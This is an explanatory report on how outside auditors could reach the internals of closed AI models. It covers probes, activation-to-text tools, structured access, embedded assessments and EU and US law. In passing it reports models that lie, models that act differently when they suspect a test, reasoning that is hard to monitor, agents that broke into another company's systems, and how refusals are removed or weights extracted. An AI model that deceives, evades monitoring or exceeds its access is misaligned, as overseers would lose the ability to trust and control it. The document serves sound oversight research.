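Hardware is not an obstacle to this audit. If the 10,000 replies and 3,000 training transcripts average 1,000 tokens each, running them through the model would take about five GPU-hours, according to the formula used for the European grant.

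The bottom row shows the most worrying result. The probes had been trained on models instructed by a system prompt to lie about simple facts. The group then tested the probes on other lies, such as falsely claiming not to know something after a user said he intended harm. Average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and Llama's probe did no better than chance on one kind of lie.

More training data made this slightly worse on average, and for some lies more access did too, probably because the probes had specialized in the first kind. A customer service assistant may lie for reasons that the training data doesn't cover, so the auditor should expect something closer to 15 than 90. She should collect more varied examples of lies before she negotiates for access to more layers.

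### Translating activations into text

An auditor using a probe must decide in advance what to look for, such as whether a reply is a lie. Newer tools describe activations in words, which could help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the two main types. One is the activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations that the auditor places in its prompt.

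A natural language autoencoder uses two fine-tuned copies of the model. The first copy reads a list of activations *h* and writes a short description *z*. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations, producing *ĥ*. Training reduces the average of

1 − cos(*ĥ*, *h*),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. A description has to contain a lot of information about the activations to score well. Nothing in the formula requires each statement in it to be true, however, so a false detail can survive if it helps the second copy.

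The tool might also just paraphrase the text that the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three models with different secrets read the same text, so any difference in the secrets named must have come from the activations. The descriptions named the model's own secret at 12–25% of positions, and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. The tool did this even though the researchers had trained it on the original model, not on the versions with secrets, which is useful for an auditor who receives a fine-tuned copy.

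Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. According to its Transformer Circuits Thread, AI agents that could use them were better at finding the root cause of the model's misbehavior than agents with baseline tools.

The tools can also detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The model might behave well only because of that suspicion, and a black-box audit could miss this. Anthropic found signs of suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often when it made the tests more realistic. Anthropic has no independent record of what the model believed, so it can't calculate how often the tools are right.

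More training doesn't always improve the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint has misled a model, and expose made-up information. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some later fell. The researchers also extended the tool to read several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of false claims it makes.

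### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic, which has the best access to Claude, has reached a mixed verdict on these methods. For years, its interpretability team mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, as Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behavior and catch it as it happens.

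The team is making progress in translating activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from full reverse engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more optimistic about full reverse engineering. He thinks researchers can already read most neurons and should use AI agents to study them on a large scale.

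Anthropic's reasons for the change also strengthen the case for white-box audits. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Pando's terms, frontier models may be moving from truthful explanations towards missing ones. Pando found that when explanations were missing, asking the model was no longer the best method.

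An outside auditor has even more reason than Anthropic to be careful with these tools, because she has less time with the model and fewer ways to check a description. If a description indicates that Claude suspected a test, she can make the test more realistic and see whether Claude's behavior changes. If she can also change activations, she can remove the signal that seems to represent this suspicion and rerun the original test.

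## How outsiders can reach the internals of closed models

Anthropic could let an outside auditor run such tests on Claude over the internet, much as researchers send experiments to NDIF, or at its offices on a company laptop. If it refused, the auditor could get access only if a law compelled Anthropic to provide it. These arrangements differ in who gets access, what auditors can read or change, where the weights stay, and what auditors may publish.

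### Structured access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (October 2023), Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies build interfaces for outside researchers. Under this approach, called structured access, each researcher would get the minimum access her work required, and the weights would stay on the company's servers. *Position Paper* (2024), an article on model access in AI governance, lists four kinds of access from their proposal. The table applies these to the Louvre example.

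| Kind of access | What a researcher could do |
| --- | --- |
| Sampling | Ask where the Louvre is and read "Paris" |
| Inspecting | Save the activations after the sixth layer |
| Modifying | Copy in activations from the Colosseum sentence and see whether the answer becomes "Rome" |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further until it answers "Rome" by itself |

Companies already sell sampling, and some sell a limited form of fine-tuning. Inspecting and modifying are what interpretability researchers lack.

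Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present NNsight as a technical standard for the kind of interface that Bucknall and Trager called for, although NDIF runs only open-weight models. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed extending the system to closed models. A researcher would write an ordinary NNsight experiment, and a server holding the closed weights would run it and return the results.

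Either the company or a neutral third party could run that server. Bau expected the NSF-funded service to be the first neutral host. A company that handed over its weights would have to trust the host's security as well as its own. If the company ran the server itself, it could watch every experiment and learn an auditor's tests in advance.

Companies might also favor friendly researchers when deciding who gets access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore suggests that universities, NAIRR or similar bodies review applicants instead. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an access program with an independent mediator.

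### Whether users could steal the weights

NDIF's published design doesn't let users read the weights directly, but a user who can change activations can work them out. For example, one step in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B multiplies a vector *x* of 14,336 neuron values by a weight matrix *W*. If she sets neuron 394 to 1 and all the others to 0, the output is exactly the column of *W* for neuron 394. Repeating this for every neuron gives her all 59 million weights in the matrix, and she can then move on to the next one.

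Bau's main technical safeguard works against this attack, because it limits how much data can leave the server, whatever the data contains. The time needed to copy a model is at least

days = size of the weights / (number of users × daily limit per user).

Developers of closed models seldom publish the models' sizes, so this estimate uses Kimi K3.1 Pro, which takes up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits, a precision that would still be useful to a thief. If each user could download at most 100 megabytes per day, one thief would need 38 years to copy the model. A hundred users working together would need 140 days, and each would have to use the full allowance every day, which the operator could easily notice.

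Honest researchers could do a lot within the same limit if they analyzed their data on the server. A probe's scores on 200,000 conversations take up less than half a megabyte. But for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, downloading one layer's raw activations for about 3,000 tokens would use up a day's allowance.

The calculation assumes that nobody breaks into the server. NNsight now sends Python source code, so a company would have to isolate users' programs well enough that none could reach the weights or get around the limit. It would also have to consider thefts from the researchers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for public models from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that the nonprofit had accidentally exposed. METR (2026)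 believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

### Copied abilities, disabled safeguards and trade secrets

A competitor can copy much of what a closed model can do without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Limiting a research interface to 100 megabytes a day wouldn't prevent this, since that is about 25 million tokens of text. But any customer can already buy that much text for $375 at the GPT-4o price that NAIRR listed. Goyal and colleagues note that people have already used ordinary interfaces to distill frontier models, extract training data and work out some of a model's characteristics. A company should therefore consider how much a research interface would add to these risks. It would probably add little to the risk of distillation.

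Misuse is a more serious objection. Removing one direction from Gemma's activations stops it from refusing requests, and a researcher with permission to modify Claude might do the same, then ask it for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting only vetted researchers modify the model, logging their experiments and checking the outputs. These safeguards would make the interface slower and less private.

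NNsight as it stands would make trade secrets hard to protect. It builds a skeleton of the model on the researcher's laptop, which would reveal a closed model's architecture in a few kilobytes, so a limit on downloads would not help. A company could instead offer access to one or two layers under neutral names. Goyal and colleagues' lie detection results suggest that access to even the layer nearest the output would be useful, but researchers still couldn't trace a computation through the whole model.

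*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different kinds of access affect model theft as an open question. The calculation above covers only one attack on one design, and a company would want much better evidence before connecting a valuable model to such a system.

No leading developer appears to have opened such an interface to outside researchers. In 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed system that provided activations. The engineering is probably not the main obstacle, since Anthropic had built Garçon for its own staff by 2021, and NNsight now works with a popular program for serving large models. But a company would bear the cost and risk, while most of the benefit would go to outsiders.

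### METR's access at Anthropic

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to bring outsiders into their offices instead. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, define an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to its employees' access. They argue that working on site can be safer than remote access, because the company can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work and control what they take out of the building. The company can also make evaluators wait before joining a competitor. But evaluators on site are likely to come across more secrets by accident.

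METR tried this on a small scale in March, when one staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several that nobody had known about. In the summer, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved or examine its activations.

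Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"; Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

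It is unclear from these terms whether METR can read or change activations. If Anthropic's risk assessors use tools that translate activations into text, METR should be able to use them too, but running new patching experiments may require more access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as either a company's risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers. The alignment researchers' level of access seems much better for work on internals, since they are more likely to run patching experiments.

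Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's review of an August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked that review altogether, although it made no redactions.

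The exception for architectures matters more for internals than for most other subjects. METR could presumably report that Claude tracks whether its own statements are false. But naming the layers and components that do this would describe the architecture, so other researchers might never see the details they need to check the result.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents outside evaluators as a solution, since they can examine this information and publish reasoned conclusions.

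Readers of an outside assessment may have to take much of it on trust. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, not just information in the categories it announced in October. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

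A company worried about an AI race has a good reason not to publish a guide to faster AI research, and METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see that evidence can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access." On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

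| Assessor | Task | Access to models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and training checkpoints, with tools and computing for tests |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints of that run |
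| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including their unedited written reasoning |

Only Goodfire's agreement explicitly covers internals. METR can sample from checkpoints to see a model's outputs at different points in training, which is useful but still black-box access. Transluce can read a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides, but this is also output. Apollo's tools might let it inspect activations, but the published description doesn't mention activations.

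Goodfire is also the assessor whose work the public will probably learn the least about. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A contractor can do good research on a model's internals, but that research isn't an independent audit.

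The other agreements provide more detail about publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two reports and may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's models, starting in early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, and OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be more capable than the released models, but it can publish results only about released models. The full report will go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

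### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

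OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that Nightingale's researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

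Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, and security researchers often accept similar delays. It is harder to justify for a finding about how a model represents deception, because publishing that finding wouldn't tell anyone how to attack a product.

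Auditors who want to study a model's internals need its activations more than they need internal messages. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes part of this case. It lists models' awareness of being tested, which black-box audits can miss, among the reasons testing a finished model isn't enough.

### What EU law allows

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. It can do this when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

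For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." The article doesn't mention weights, activations or gradients. A tool that reads activations would seem to be an appropriate technical means, and it would be odd if the Commission could request the source code but not the activations that the code computes. Still, a company could argue that a particular evaluation didn't require activations. If the company wrongly refused access, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

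The weights could stay on the company's servers during an evaluation. The EU AI Act obliges officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn the conclusion of an evaluation but not the experiments behind it. University researchers and auditors have no right to request access under Article 92 and would have to wait for the Commission to appoint them.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office has had these powers for only four months, and it isn't clear whether it has used them to examine a model.

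The EU's code of practice for these models covers more outsiders. It is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues point out that it requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions. Signatories are also supposed to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to a model's chains of thought and to versions with the fewest safeguards.

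As for internals, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. A company could conclude, perhaps correctly, that a test of dangerous knowledge requires only inputs and outputs. An evaluator who planned to use a probe would have a stronger case for access to activations. The AI Office could help such evaluators by publishing guidance on what kind of access each type of test requires.

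### What US law would allow

US federal law gives auditors no comparable power. The companies' commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, are voluntary. Anthropic describes them as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without letting anyone see a model's activations.

Existing state laws are mainly about procedures. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the audit checks whether developers comply with the law's rules on their safety frameworks, and an auditor could do much of that from documents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these incidents so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face didn't have to be reported.

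Three proposals in Congress, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Most relevant provision | How it might affect access to internals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | Depends on what the regulator asks to examine |
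| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator could make approval conditional on deeper tests |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators would be close to the systems that read activations |

The last column is an inference from the provisions, and the details would matter a lot. A government evaluator in Anthropic's offices might have less useful access than METR has now if the company could block her experiments. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals is law, so nobody has used the powers they contain.

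Like Article 92, these proposals would mainly give access to governments. They would help an independent auditor only if the regulator hired her or published enough for her to use.

### How the routes compare with public infrastructure

| Route | Who can use it | Closed models' internals | Whether others can repeat the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDIF and public computing | Any eligible researcher | No | Yes, with the same weights and code |
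| Company-run interface | Vetted researchers, if a company built one | Yes, within set limits | Yes, as long as the company keeps that version available |
| Embedded assessment | A few people per company | Explicitly for Goodfire, unclear or absent for the others | Only if another team gets the same access |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and its appointed experts | Probably | Only with the Commission's help |

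Public infrastructure can serve many more people than private arrangements with AI companies. Apollo and METR each have six people in their arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, while any researcher with a US affiliation can sign up for NDIF. A larger group is more likely to include someone who notices a mistake or tries an unusual idea.

The other advantage is reproducibility. If a researcher publishes an NNsight script for Llama 3.1 405B, a skeptic can rerun it or add a control. Outsiders can't do that with an embedded evaluator's experiment on an unreleased checkpoint. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said of METR's access that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise also matter.

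Embedded evaluators, however, can study the systems that matter most to an auditor, including models that a company uses internally before releasing them. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A research interface limited to released models would have the same weakness.

Companies can give outsiders partial access to a closed model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, proposes matching each type of access to its security risks and setting time limits. Some important experiments would need very little access, such as Singh and colleagues' control for introspection, which tests whether a model confuses an altered prompt with a change to its activations.

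METR's staff could run that control on Claude if Anthropic let them change its activations, or the researchers could send Anthropic their code for an employee to run while an outside evaluator watched. The result would be a few hundred short replies that contained no weights, revealed nothing about the architecture beyond what the researchers already assumed, and were of little use to a competitor. Anthropic would struggle to justify refusing on security grounds, although it could still object to the staff time.
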